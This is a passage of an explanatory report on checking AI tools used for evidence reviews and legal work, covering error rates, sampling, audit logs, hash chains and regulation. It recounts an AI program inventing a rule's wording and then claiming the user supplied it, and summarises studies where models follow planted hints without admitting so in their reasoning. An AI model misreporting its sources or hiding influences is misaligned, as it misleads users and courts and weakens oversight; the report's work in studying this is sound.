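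The analyst can test this by changing 17% to 27% throughout a copy of the trial report and running the extraction again. If the tool still returns 17%, it didn't take the number from the document. If it returns 27%, it probably did, at least on that run. The result doesn't show why the tool chose this outcome over four others in the same table, so she should repeat the test with a different outcome.

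*EviStreams* (2026) describes a platform that shows every extracted value beside its supporting passage. Two reviewers assess the values without seeing each other's decisions, and an adjudicator resolves disagreements. This is a good way to check accuracy, but displaying the source more clearly can't establish faithfulness, because the reviewers see the passage the tool offers and not the process that produced the value.

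Asking the tool where its answer came from is less reliable still, as a case at the law firm Pinsent Masons demonstrated in 2026.

### Pinsent Masons and the invented rule

Pinsent Masons asked the High Court in London to transfer several insolvency cases from a practitioner who was moving to another firm. Its draft order would also have released him from liability for his work on them. The judge asked what power the court had to do this for liquidations, and on 30 March the firm replied by letter with what looked like the text of Rule 12.37(5) of the insolvency rules. Judge Mullen (2026), in *Re an Office-Holder; Cork v Smith*, recalls being surprised that such a clear rule existed. The judge looked it up on the government's legislation website and found that the real rule is about who may apply for a transfer. A search of the rules for phrases from the letter found nothing.

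The full judgment, which the National Archives publishes as *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*, quotes at length from a junior associate's chats with an AI program that the firm was piloting. When the associate asked for the exact words of the rule, the program's answer contained invented wording, with a warning that it wasn't fully confident of the text and that the associate should check it on the legislation website. Ten days later the associate asked again and got the same text with a similar warning. The program then tried to look up the rule and failed.

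When the associate asked where the quotation had come from, the program answered that it came from the associate's own message, although the program had invented the words itself. It then recommended checking the official text or, failing that, removing the quotation marks and presenting the words as a paraphrase. The associate removed the quotation marks but left the introduction "provides as follows", and sent the letter nine minutes after the program's last message.

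Two senior lawyers had approved the draft. The partner accepted the quotation without checking it and called the draft "good to go". The senior associate gave it only a cursory review because the partner had already looked at it. Neither knew that the associate had used AI.

A link to the official rule, displayed beside the quotation, would probably have helped these two. They had no reason to suspect the text, and either of them could have seen the mismatch in under a minute. A link seems less likely to have helped the associate, who already had the name of the website and several reminders to visit it. To prevent the error, the program would have had to copy quotations only from text it had retrieved, and leave a gap when retrieval failed. The firm could also have held every letter to a court until someone had compared its quotations with the originals.

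Even these measures wouldn't have stopped the firm's second letter, and working links would have made it look more convincing. After the judge pointed out that the quoted text didn't exist, the associate used the program to help write an explanation. The letter listed several parts of Rule 12.37 and claimed that the quotation had been a summary of them. Those parts are real, and the senior associate checked that the letter described them accurately. But they don't say what the invented text said, and on the evidence before the judge, nobody had drawn the text from them. The program had helped to assemble them afterwards.

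The judge accepted that the two senior lawyers hadn't meant to mislead the court, but publicly admonished them and the firm. The judge left further investigation to the solicitors' regulator, to which the firm had already reported itself, and made no final findings about the associate, who hadn't given a statement.

### Deloitte Australia's report to the government

In 2025 Deloitte Australia reviewed the system that Australia's employment department uses to penalise jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The published report cited academic works that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that its team had used a generative AI model, and it agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee of about A$440,000. It did not say that AI had caused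 the errors.

Source links would have helped more here than at Pinsent Masons. Software could have flagged the references to nonexistent books without anyone reading them, because the links wouldn't have worked. A text search of the judgment would also have failed to find the quotation. But the links would have prevented publication only if Deloitte had required somebody to resolve every failure first. Otherwise they would have helped Rudge find the errors faster.

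Replacing the references didn't necessarily fix the problem. Rudge noticed that the corrected version sometimes gave several new references in place of one false one, which suggested to him that the original claim hadn't rested on any particular source. The new references might be accurate, but they can't have informed a sentence that was already written. The department said that the report's substance and recommendations hadn't changed. That may be true, since the review also drew on other evidence, but a reader would want to know which evidence the recommendations depended on.

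### How often tools get it wrong

Cases like these show what can happen but not how often. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a barrister's count of false-citation cases in the UK reached 100 in October 2026. The count includes suspected and confirmed cases. An error rate can't be calculated from it because nobody knows how many court documents lawyers prepared with AI and got right.

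In 2024, Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, ran the best-known test of legal AI tools, which is now out of date. They put about 200 legal questions to research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, and counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. The products hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions, although they searched real legal databases and linked to what they found. One answer applied a test for abortion laws from a 1992 Supreme Court case that the Court had overruled in 2022. The case exists and contains the test, so only checking whether it was still good law would have caught the mistake.

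The companies have since changed their products, so those percentages are no longer a good basis for choosing one, but they do show the limits of some common advice. In IT Brew's *When AI is your law-clerk assistant*, John LaBarre, general counsel at the legal AI company Harvey, recommends tools that cite their sources as one way to minimise hallucinations. This is a sensible first requirement, but the 2024 products met it and still hallucinated.

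Researchers have more recent results for tools that extract data from scientific papers, where each value is in effect a claim about its source. The results vary a lot:

- *Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method for Literature Search* compared Elicit's answers with published reviews on glaucoma. Of 1,274 answers, 51.4% were accurate, 13.7% were right but lacked detail, 22.4% were missing and 12.5% were wrong. A general tool for questioning documents, ChatPDF, was accurate slightly more often, at 60.3%, but was also wrong slightly more often.
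- *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* covered seven types of information from 20 randomised trials. Elicit's entry conflicted with the human one in only 4.3% of comparisons, but in 45.7% the two matched only partly. In 29.3%, Elicit extracted more than the person had.
- *Evaluating the AI tool Elicit as a semi-automated second reviewer* (2025) used 602 data points from studies of psychology and skin disease. Elicit got 81.4% right and human reviewers 86.7%.

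Missing values deserve more attention than they usually get, because an omission has no link for the analyst to click. In *What level of automation is "good enough"?*, Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026) found that all the models they tested were precise but left out key information. In its account of how it evaluated Systematic Review, Elicit cites a test by Australia's national science agency in which Elicit missed almost nothing when extracting data about fisheries management. That result is hard to reconcile with the 22.4% in the glaucoma test unless performance depends heavily on the subject and on what users ask for.

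What users ask for probably explains part of it. EviStreams' developers tested three families of models on four sets of clinical papers and found that how each field was defined affected quality far more than which model was used. Li and colleagues got their best results from customised prompts, which raised the share of information found by up to 15%. The insurer should therefore define "hospital admissions" exactly, including whether it means admissions for any cause, before it pays for a better model.

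People also make mistakes when extracting data. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (2025) compared AI-assisted extraction with a human-only process in real reviews, using assessors who didn't know which method had produced the data. Across 9,341 values, the AI-assisted process was right 91% of the time and the human-only process 89%. Omissions were the most common error in both.

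### Elicit's noninferiority trial

Elicit reports a much lower error rate from a randomised noninferiority trial. In its May 2026 announcement, Elicit says its tool's hallucination rate of 1.0% matched that of experienced human reviewers across 5,100 data points. The company cites a preprint, so the result had not yet gone through journal peer review.

In a noninferiority trial, researchers decide in advance how much worse a new method may be, then test whether it stays within that margin. This suits Elicit's question better than an ordinary comparison, in which a real difference can fail to reach statistical significance. In the skin disease test, the gap of about five percentage points between Elicit and the human reviewers wasn't statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that the two were equally good.

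The trial's conclusion depends on the margin. If human reviewers hallucinate 1% of values and the researchers allow two extra percentage points, a tool with a true rate of 2.9% could count as noninferior even though it hallucinates nearly three times as often. Elicit's announcement doesn't give the margin. It also omits how the trial divided the 5,100 data points, how the researchers defined a hallucination, what kinds of papers they used, and who funded the work. A buyer should look for these details in the preprint before relying on the 1.0% figure.

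The definition is especially important because "hallucination" usually means something the tool made up. The 38% in the insurer's first review wouldn't count, because the trial report did contain it, and neither would a missing value. In the same announcement, Elicit reports 96% accuracy for extracting methods, participants and interventions, which leaves 4% wrong or incomplete. That list omits results, such as the reduction in hospital admissions, which are the values the insurer most needs.

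The 1.0% figure may still be right. If it holds for the insurer's papers, invented numbers are rare, and the analyst should spend most of her time checking for real numbers that are in the wrong place and for numbers that are missing.

### Sampling claims or checking all of them

The insurer can measure the error rate on its own papers. Suppose the analyst picks 60 claims at random, checks each one perfectly and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance that all 60 claims were right would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so a clean sample would be unlikely. The exact 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, which is 4.9%.

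When a sample of claims contains no errors, dividing three by the sample size gives a quick approximation of how high the true error rate could be. Likewise, if none of the 90 people in the small kidney trial had suffered kidney damage, the true rate could still have been about 3%.

| Claims checked | Upper bound if none is wrong | Upper bound if one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
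| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

The calculation assumes that the analyst catches every error in the claims she checks. If she catches only 70% of them, finding no errors in 60 claims is consistent with an error rate of about 7%. The calculation also assumes that she chose the claims at random from the whole table. Errors often come in groups, because one badly scanned report can cause errors in 20 values, so checking 60 claims from three reports would reveal much less than checking 60 from all 100 reports.

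Sampling is enough when she wants to know whether the tool is generally reliable and no single error would do much harm. For the descriptive fields, such as each trial's country, an error rate of up to 5% might be acceptable. But she needs to check every value that could change the decision if it were wrong. If exactly one of the 600 critical values in the insurer's table is badly wrong, a random sample of 60 has a 90% chance of missing it. Every citation in a court filing also needs checking, because one invented case is enough to mislead the judge.

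Some teams check everything the AI tool extracts. *Barriers and facilitators to initiating and adhering to harm reduction services*, a published review about people who inject drugs, used Elicit to extract the data, and the reviewers then checked all of it themselves. That is reasonable for one review, but an organisation that runs dozens will want a method that takes less work.

It takes less work to have the tool flag uncertain values for a person to review. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) describes a system that typically flags no more than 10% of values. Its developers report that the flags caught most of the inaccurate values in practice, but flags miss errors in values the tool treats as certain. If the insurer used flags, the analyst should also check a random sample of the unflagged values and calculate their error rate separately.

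Checking the claims in a table can't reveal what the table leaves out. When the same developers asked a single AI model to extract the results of a cancer trial in one attempt, it made at least one error in eight of the 12 rows it should have produced and omitted another two. Someone who followed every link in the finished table would still have missed those two rows. To estimate omissions, the analyst has to start from the sources. She could pick 60 results at random from the trial reports and count how many reached the table.

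## Keeping a record that shows how a decision was reached

The analyst can sample rows and follow links while she is working on the review. After the committee has voted, the manufacturer may appeal against a refusal, or a journal may correct one of the eight trials, and a colleague who took no part in the review has to work out what happened. By then the analyst may have left and the vendor may have replaced the model, so the colleague depends on the audit trail.

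### What the record must contain

To let someone reconstruct one decision, the audit trail should hold:

- the question, the protocol and any later amendments
- every input, including the version of each source and the date the tool retrieved it
- the name and version of each model, the exact prompt, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary
- each tool call, such as a database search, and what it returned
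- intermediate outputs, including rejected records and failed attempts
- each human edit, with the old value and the new one
- each approval or refusal, with the person's name, the time and the reason they gave.

Alnasir (2026), in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, points out that a record of task B following task A doesn't explain why the software chose B over C. If a model made the choice, the record also needs the model's version, its input, the rule or threshold, and the resulting branch. If the model's output is a probability, the record may need to include its confidence too. For example, a record needs both the study's score and the cut-off to explain why Elicit rejected an eligible study in Lau and Golder's test.

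For the largest trial in the heart drug review, a shortened record might look like this:

| No. | Time | Who or what | What happened | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 May, 9:02 | Retrieval software | Saved the trial report, journal version of 4 March | – |
| 2 | 12 May, 9:14 | Extraction model 3.1, prompt 12, temperature 0 | Entered 38% as the reduction in hospital admissions | 1 |
| 3 | 12 May, 10:31 | The analyst, on her own login | Changed 38% to 17%, because 38% covers only severe disease and the protocol asks for all patients | 1, 2 |
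| 4 | 12 May, 10:52 | The analyst | Accepted the extraction table | 3, and the records for the other seven trials |
| 5 | 12 May, 10:53 | Calculation script 2.0 | Combined the eight results into a 17% reduction | 4 |
| 6 | 14 May, 14:20 | The committee | Voted to cover the tablet | 5 |

Starting from the vote, a colleague can follow the last column back to the trial report in four steps and see that a person changed the number with the most influence on the result, and why. If the tool had overwritten 38 with 17, the final table would be just as accurate. But nobody could later discover that the extraction model had confused a subgroup with the whole trial, or think to check its other reviews for the same mistake.

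People have to record their reasons when they make a decision. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Kalinin and colleagues, who reconstructed what had happened on microscopes from the instruments' traces but could not fully recover why. Luthra and colleagues therefore kept every message in three X-ray experiments that one scientist ran with a team of AI agents. Another AI agent then went through the transcripts to identify who had proposed, decided or corrected each thing. Depending on the experiment, between 59% and 68% of error corrections involved more than one participant, which a log with a single name beside each change would not have shown.

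The reconstruction depends on a language model's reading of the messages, although separate readings had to agree and people checked samples. A full transcript is also a poor substitute for a short explanation, because nobody at the insurer would read the messages from more than 50 hours of experiments to find out why one cell changed.

### Describing the record in a standard form

The insurer's search, extraction and calculation may run on software from three companies, each with its own log format. PROV is a common vocabulary for such records from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines three basic types:

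- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a trial report, a prompt or a table.
- An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. The extraction step is an activity.
- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent. It can be a person, an organisation or running software.

PROV uses relations to connect entities, activities and agents. In the insurer's case, the extraction used the trial report and generated a table. The analyst was responsible for the extraction and acted on behalf of the insurer. Her corrected table is a new entity derived from the first, so both versions stay in the record. PROV can also include the plan an agent was supposed to follow, such as the insurer's protocol, so that a reader can compare it with what the agent did.

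"Agent" has a broader meaning in PROV than in "AI agent", and the 2013 standard has no specific terms for prompts or model calls. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. In this extension, an AI agent is one type of PROV agent. When the AI agent runs a tool, the record links that run to any model calls behind it. Each model call is an activity that uses a prompt and a particular model, with its provider and settings, and generates a response. These records go into the same graph as the ordinary steps, so a single query can trace a final result back through an AI agent's decision to the raw data.

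Souza and colleagues developed the extension for a project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in which an AI agent would help control a metal 3D printer. The agent makes a decision for each layer, and each decision influences the next, so one error could spread through the whole part. An engineer who notices a strange decision at layer 2 could trace it back to the prompt, scores and sensor readings that led to it, and forward to every later layer it affected.

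The forward search would be particularly useful to the insurer. If a journal corrected one of the trials, the analyst could list every table, summary and coverage decision that used the old version. So far, the researchers have demonstrated these queries only on a workflow that imitates the printer's. Their software records only the AI agent's name and identifier, although the design allows for recording the versions of the agent's tools.

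### How a hash chain reveals later changes

A standard format doesn't stop anyone from rewriting the record. After the vote, somebody could edit record 3 to make it look as if the tool had found the 17% by itself. A hash chain makes such an edit detectable. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small open-source library, released in July, that builds a hash chain for AI-assisted work.

The chain relies on a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string called a digest. The same data always gives the same digest. Changing even one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct different data with the same digest. AuditWeave uses a standard function, SHA-256, whose digests are usually written as 64 characters. With invented digests of four characters, the insurer's chain would work as follows:

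1. The software writes record 1 and computes its digest, 7c1e.
2. It writes record 2, includes 7c1e in it, and computes the digest of the whole record, b940.
3. It includes b940 in record 3, whose digest is 25fa, and continues in the same way to the end.
4. To verify the chain, anyone with a copy recomputes every digest and compares it with the stored one.

The digest of record *i* is *d*ᵢ = H(*i*, *c*ᵢ, *d*ᵢ₋₁), where H is the hash function, *c*ᵢ is the content of the record and *d*ᵢ₋₁ is the digest of the previous record.

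If someone edits record 3, its recomputed digest no longer matches the stored digest, 25fa, and verification fails there. If they also replace the stored digest, verification fails at record 4, which still contains 25fa.

Nakrani edited, reordered, deleted and inserted records, 500 times each, and verification detected all 2,000 changes. Nakrani acknowledges that this result follows from how a hash chain works, so the test mainly confirms that the program does what it should. For a buyer, the more useful finding is that the protection takes almost no computing time. Recording an event took about 22 millionths of a second, and verifying 100,000 events took 1.2 seconds.

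A buyer should ask how the chain is protected from whoever controls its storage. That person can edit record 3 and then recompute every digest after it, which produces a different but consistent chain. Someone could also cut records off the end of a simple chain without making the rest inconsistent. The remedy is to put the latest digest somewhere the insurer can't alter it, for instance by sending it to an outside auditor right after the vote. AuditWeave doesn't do this yet, so its chain protects well against careless changes by a colleague but not against tampering by the insurer's own IT department.

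Even with an outside copy, a hash chain can't prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the tool mislabels the 38% as "all patients", or a colleague approves the table on the analyst's login, the chain preserves the wrong label or the wrong name. It also can't reveal events that nobody recorded. A manufacturer could keep a flawless chain for the version of its review that it submits and none for the versions it abandoned. When a vendor advertises a "tamper-proof log", the buyer should ask which events the software records automatically and which it records only if somebody chooses to.

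### A correct result under the wrong authority

A complete and unaltered record may show that the tool reached the right answer by relying on something it shouldn't have used. Suppose the insurer's approved policy covers drugs that reduce admissions by at least 10%, while an abandoned draft says 15%. The tool finds the draft and recommends the tablet because its 17% reduction is above the draft's minimum. The approved policy would have led to the same recommendation, so a test of accuracy would count this as a success. But if the next drug reduced admissions by 12%, the same mistake would lead the tool to recommend refusing a drug that the approved policy covers.

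*Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) measures whether an AI tool cites the records that govern a decision, separately from the tool's accuracy. Salas, an independent researcher, built a system called MATRIX that records the policies, facts, tasks and evidence behind an AI agent's work. Let *G* be the set of records that govern a decision and *C* the set that the tool cites as governing it. The citations are sound if *C* ⊆ *G*, meaning that every record the tool cites governs the decision. They are complete if *G* ⊆ *C*, meaning that the tool cites every record that governs the decision.

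In one test by Salas, a model had to choose an action in five invented workplace scenarios, using 13 records that included drafts, expired waivers and policies from other areas. It went through each scenario three times with ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, searching for documents and then answering from them. The model chose the expected action in all 15 runs, but in six of them it cited records that had no authority over the case. All six came from the two scenarios where no policy applied and the model should have cited nothing. For a harmless change to the colours of an internal tool, for example, it cited the company's standard for its public brand.

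MATRIX adds a step in which the model first determines which records apply. There were no wrong citations when this step ran only in cases the model had flagged as needing a policy, and two when it ran in every case. Because the step also adds model calls, the improvement may be due to those calls and not to the record.

Salas found the same gap in how tools finish work and handle changes. In a simulated check of a new supplier, one required piece of evidence was missing. The ordinary workflow marked the check complete in all three runs, even though the model had just reviewed its own plan. MATRIX kept the task open. In another test, also run three times, a policy change affected one of six tasks. MATRIX repeated only that task in each run, while a workflow with no record of dependencies had to repeat all six, for a total of 3 repeated tasks versus 18. Both ended up with current results.

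MATRIX failed its most instructive test. Salas wrote a rule to check whether a file contained every type of authority that a decision required, and it worked on Salas's own examples. Salas then had AI agents in separate roles write and review 30 new files. The rule blocked all 23 incomplete files but also all seven complete ones, so it did no better than a rule that rejects everything. Software can enforce a rule perfectly and keep an excellent record of doing so even if the rule is wrong.

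Salas wrote nearly all the scenarios, and repeated runs of one scenario aren't independent cases. The tests therefore show that right answers can rest on the wrong authority, but a buyer can't use them to estimate how often this happens. The insurer's record should state the version and status of every policy the tool relies on, so that readers can tell when one is a draft. Before the insurer trusts a completeness rule, someone who didn't write it should test it on old files.

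### Whether the displayed reasoning produced the answer

The reasoning that many AI tools display is a different kind of evidence from a logged event. When a log shows that the extraction model received a certain report at 9:14 and returned "38%", software outside the model observed both events. The model writes its reasoning, just as it writes its answer, so a log of that text proves that the model wrote it but not that it accurately describes how the model reached the answer.

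Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing something in the question and checking whether the answer and the explanation change consistently. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of ordinary questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", and collected ten answers to each question. The correct answer can be yes for only one question in each pair.

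In their clearest example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no, explaining that India is in the northern hemisphere. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it again answered no, this time explaining that "south of" has little meaning for places on different continents. Each explanation sounds reasonable alone. The model answered no in 198 of 200 attempts at the first question and 126 of 200 at the second.

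Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors followed a general bias towards yes or no. By that measure, the rate ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. The low figures are encouraging, but a model can give consistent answers and still misdescribe how it reached them. The researchers also couldn't rule out that reversing a question leads a model to recall different facts, in which case both explanations might be faithful.

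Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 multiple-choice questions from medical exams. They blanked out one stated reasoning step at a time and ran the model again. Removing a step changed the answer for only about 10% of the steps. The other 90% may still have contributed, because removing one step can't distinguish an unnecessary step from one whose content another step repeats (*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, 2026). Similarly, a doctor who has three good reasons for a diagnosis might still make it with only two.

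In another test, whose results are harder to dismiss, the same researchers added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, although they had answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly without hints. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it about half the time. A doctor reading an explanation that left out the hint would have seen a medical argument for the wrong answer and no sign that the answer came from the hint.

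Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a much larger version with 12 models that anyone can download, 498 questions and six types of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. In 10,276 of them, the model switched to the wrong answer that the hint suggested. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model. The lowest rate for any type of hint was 35.5%, for a claim that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. The rate for a professor's supposed opinion was 53.9%.

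These percentages depend on the judging method. When Young used a single AI model as the judge, the overall rate was 69.7%. A combination of keyword matching and three other AI judges gave 82.6% for the same cases. For one of the models, Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. A vendor that quotes a faithfulness score should therefore explain how it decided what counts as an acknowledgement.

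It also matters which text the tool saves. Reasoning models write a long "thinking" text before the answer that the user sees. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for words related to the hint, in 10,506 cases where a model had followed one:

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the thinking text only | 55.4% |
| In both texts | 32.4% |
| In neither | 11.8% |
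| In the answer only | 0.5% |

In the most extreme case, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used such words in its thinking text 93% of the time but in none of its 819 answers. The keyword search is crude because it misses paraphrases and includes common words, such as "source" and "pattern", that a model might use for other reasons. Still, a tool that saves only the explanation in the final answer probably discards much of the useful evidence.

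These experiments mostly used models that are now at least a year old, but newer models haven't necessarily improved in this respect. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor.

If the provider makes the model's thinking text available, it is worth keeping in the record, labelled as the model's output. If the insurer's analyst reads in it that the model took 38% from the manufacturer's press release, she can investigate that, but the press release may still have influenced the model even if the text doesn't mention it. The entry explaining a decision should give the reason of the person who made it.

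### Limiting what each step can see

A developer might reply that nobody needs the model's own account if the workflow controls what each step receives. The insurer's extraction step could receive only one trial report and the definition of the outcome, without the press release, the other trials or the result the finance director hopes for. The log would then contain everything the step received.

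This argument is strong for inputs. In the experiments with hints, the models gave wrong answers because the hint was in the prompt. A step that never receives a professor's opinion can't defer to it, and a reviewer can confirm from the log that the opinion was absent, without relying on the model to admit its influence. Dividing the work may also make the stated reasoning more reliable. Young cites Radhakrishnan and colleagues, who found that models' reasoning was more faithful when the models first broke a question into smaller ones.

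But the log shows what the model could have used, which may be much more than it did use. PROV makes the same distinction. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint and never puts it on the canvas. The activity used the paint and produced a painting, but the painting doesn't derive from that paint. Similarly, the extraction step might take its number from a misleading sentence in the abstract of a 30-page report, while the log lists the whole report as the input.

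At every step, the model also draws on what it learned in training, which no input log contains. A reviewer can't tell from the log alone whether the model took a figure from memory, but can test this by changing the figure in a copy of the report and running the model again.

A developer can also restrict a step too much. If the extraction step received only the results table, it might miss the note in the text explaining that one column covers patients with severe disease. This would shorten the log but make the 38% error more likely.

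The developer can avoid the problem in some steps by using ordinary software instead of a model. Young mentions a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into program code, which ordinary software then runs. Anyone can read the code to see exactly how the answer was calculated, although the translation could still be wrong. The insurer should certainly combine its eight results this way. Nobody has a comparable method for judging whether a trial's patients resemble the insurer's, so the record can show only the inputs and output of that judgement, not how the model got from one to the other.

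### What the AI Act and auditing standards require

The EU AI Act's logging requirements cover only high-risk systems. They would probably apply to the tool that judges patients' eligibility for the tablet but not to the one that reviews the evidence.

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and significant changes to the system, and monitor how it operates. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer. Both must keep them for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other laws, such as data protection law, provide otherwise.

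As Salas observes, Article 12 requires logging that supports traceability but doesn't prescribe an architecture. It gives a detailed list only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the period of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. Nothing in the three articles specifically requires a reviewer using the eligibility tool to record why she upheld a refusal. Six months could also be too short. If a patient challenges a refusal after a year, the insurer may already have deleted the logs without breaking this rule.

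Financial auditors have more demanding rules, which apply whether or not they use AI. In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board regulates the auditors of listed companies. Its documentation standard, AS 1215, requires enough detail for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job to understand the procedures, the evidence and the conclusions. That person must also be able to tell who did the work, who reviewed it and when. The firm must keep the file for seven years. Once the file is final, the firm can't remove anything from it, and every addition needs a date, a name and a reason. The international standard, ISA 230, also requires enough detail for an experienced auditor who is new to the job.

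An auditor might use an AI tool to read 1,000 leases and flag unusual terms. A log kept only for the AI Act's six-month minimum would cover a fraction of the seven years. It might also record that the tool flagged 12 leases but not why the auditor decided that all 12 were acceptable, so she has to add her reasons herself. A hash chain would help the firm show that nobody altered the file afterwards, but Nakrani says that using AuditWeave doesn't by itself establish compliance with any regulation.

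Other professions would do well to borrow the test of the experienced newcomer. Before the insurer buys a tool, it could give an analyst from another team the record of one finished review and ask her to explain how the committee arrived at 17%. If she can't explain it without asking someone, the record is incomplete.

### What records cost

A detailed log copies sensitive information into another place. The eligibility tool's prompts would contain patients' medical histories, and a law firm's would contain its clients' secrets. AuditWeave can store a document's digest instead of the document. Anyone with the original can later confirm that it is exactly the file the tool used, while someone who steals the log gets only the digest.

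Storing a digest in place of the data protects short or predictable data less well. If a record contains only the digest of a patient's date of birth, a thief can compute the digest of every possible date and find the one that matches. A digest is also useless as evidence once nobody has the original, so the insurer still has to store the documents, with tighter access than the log.

Keeping documents separate from the chain also helps with deletion. Data protection law may require the insurer to erase a patient's information once the information is no longer needed. Removing a record from the middle of a hash chain would make verification fail. If the chain contains only digests, the insurer can delete the medical file and leave the chain intact. It will then be unable to reconstruct the decision about that patient, so it should allow for appeals when it sets the retention period.

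Records can also end up in court. In many countries, a party to a lawsuit has to hand over relevant documents and stop deleting them once it expects the lawsuit. The associate at Pinsent Masons probably didn't expect those chats with the AI program to appear in a public judgment. This was embarrassing for the firm, but without the chats the court would have had much more trouble finding out what went wrong.

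Staff who know that others may read their records may write guarded reasons or move the real discussion to the telephone. An organisation can discourage this by asking for short factual reasons, such as "38% covers severe disease only", and by telling staff in advance what it keeps and who may read it. It should also ask its lawyers which records would be confidential in a dispute, since the rules differ between countries.

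Storing everything still won't guarantee that anyone can run the analysis again. Alnasir lists what a model's result can depend on, including the model's weights, how the software prepares the data, random seeds and even small numerical differences between types of hardware. A customer who uses a model over the internet controls few of these. Young's result for DeepSeek-R1 was very different from an earlier study's. One possible explanation was that the company hosting the model had updated it since then, but Young couldn't tell whether it had.

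The insurer could avoid some of this by running a downloadable model on its own computers and keeping a copy, though it might have to accept a weaker model. With a hosted model, it should assume that a rerun in two years will give a different answer or be impossible. It therefore has to save the outputs, including the 1,412 search results and the reason for each screening decision, along with the settings that produced them. A colleague can then reread what the tool did in May even if no one can reproduce it. If she does rerun the review and gets 15% instead of 17%, she can use the saved tables to find the rows that differ.

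## Making human review catch errors

The record of the heart drug review shows that the analyst corrected one number and accepted the extraction table at 10:52, but not how many other wrong numbers she would have missed. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that people don't always review AI output effectively or consistently, though organisations often assume that a qualified reviewer will find most of an AI tool's mistakes. Researchers have measured how well doctors review AI output in many experiments, and an insurer or law firm can run a similar test on its own staff.

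### Whether people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analyzed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* On average, people using AI did better than people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.39).

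How well people did with AI help depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. In one set of experiments, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%. People who saw the AI's advice reached 69%, so they would have done better to accept it every time. With photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to distrust advice about it.

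Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier ones. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the much smaller set of results that included the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong, but agreement with the 2024 result makes the overall pattern more believable. The results vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular tool.

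These averages suggest that the insurer's analyst shouldn't spend her time repeating judgements that the tool makes better than she does. In the 2026 analysis, experiments in which people and AI handled different parts of a task had better results on both comparisons. That finding is exploratory, because those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways. The averages don't mean that the insurer should let its tool decide alone. Most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis asked people to choose from a fixed set of options that the AI had also judged, while the analyst knows things the tool doesn't, such as which patients the insurer covers.

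### How doctors respond to good and bad advice

Giving doctors a language model doesn't always help them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) asked 50 US doctors to diagnose written cases using either the usual reference sources alone or those sources plus GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who didn't have it.

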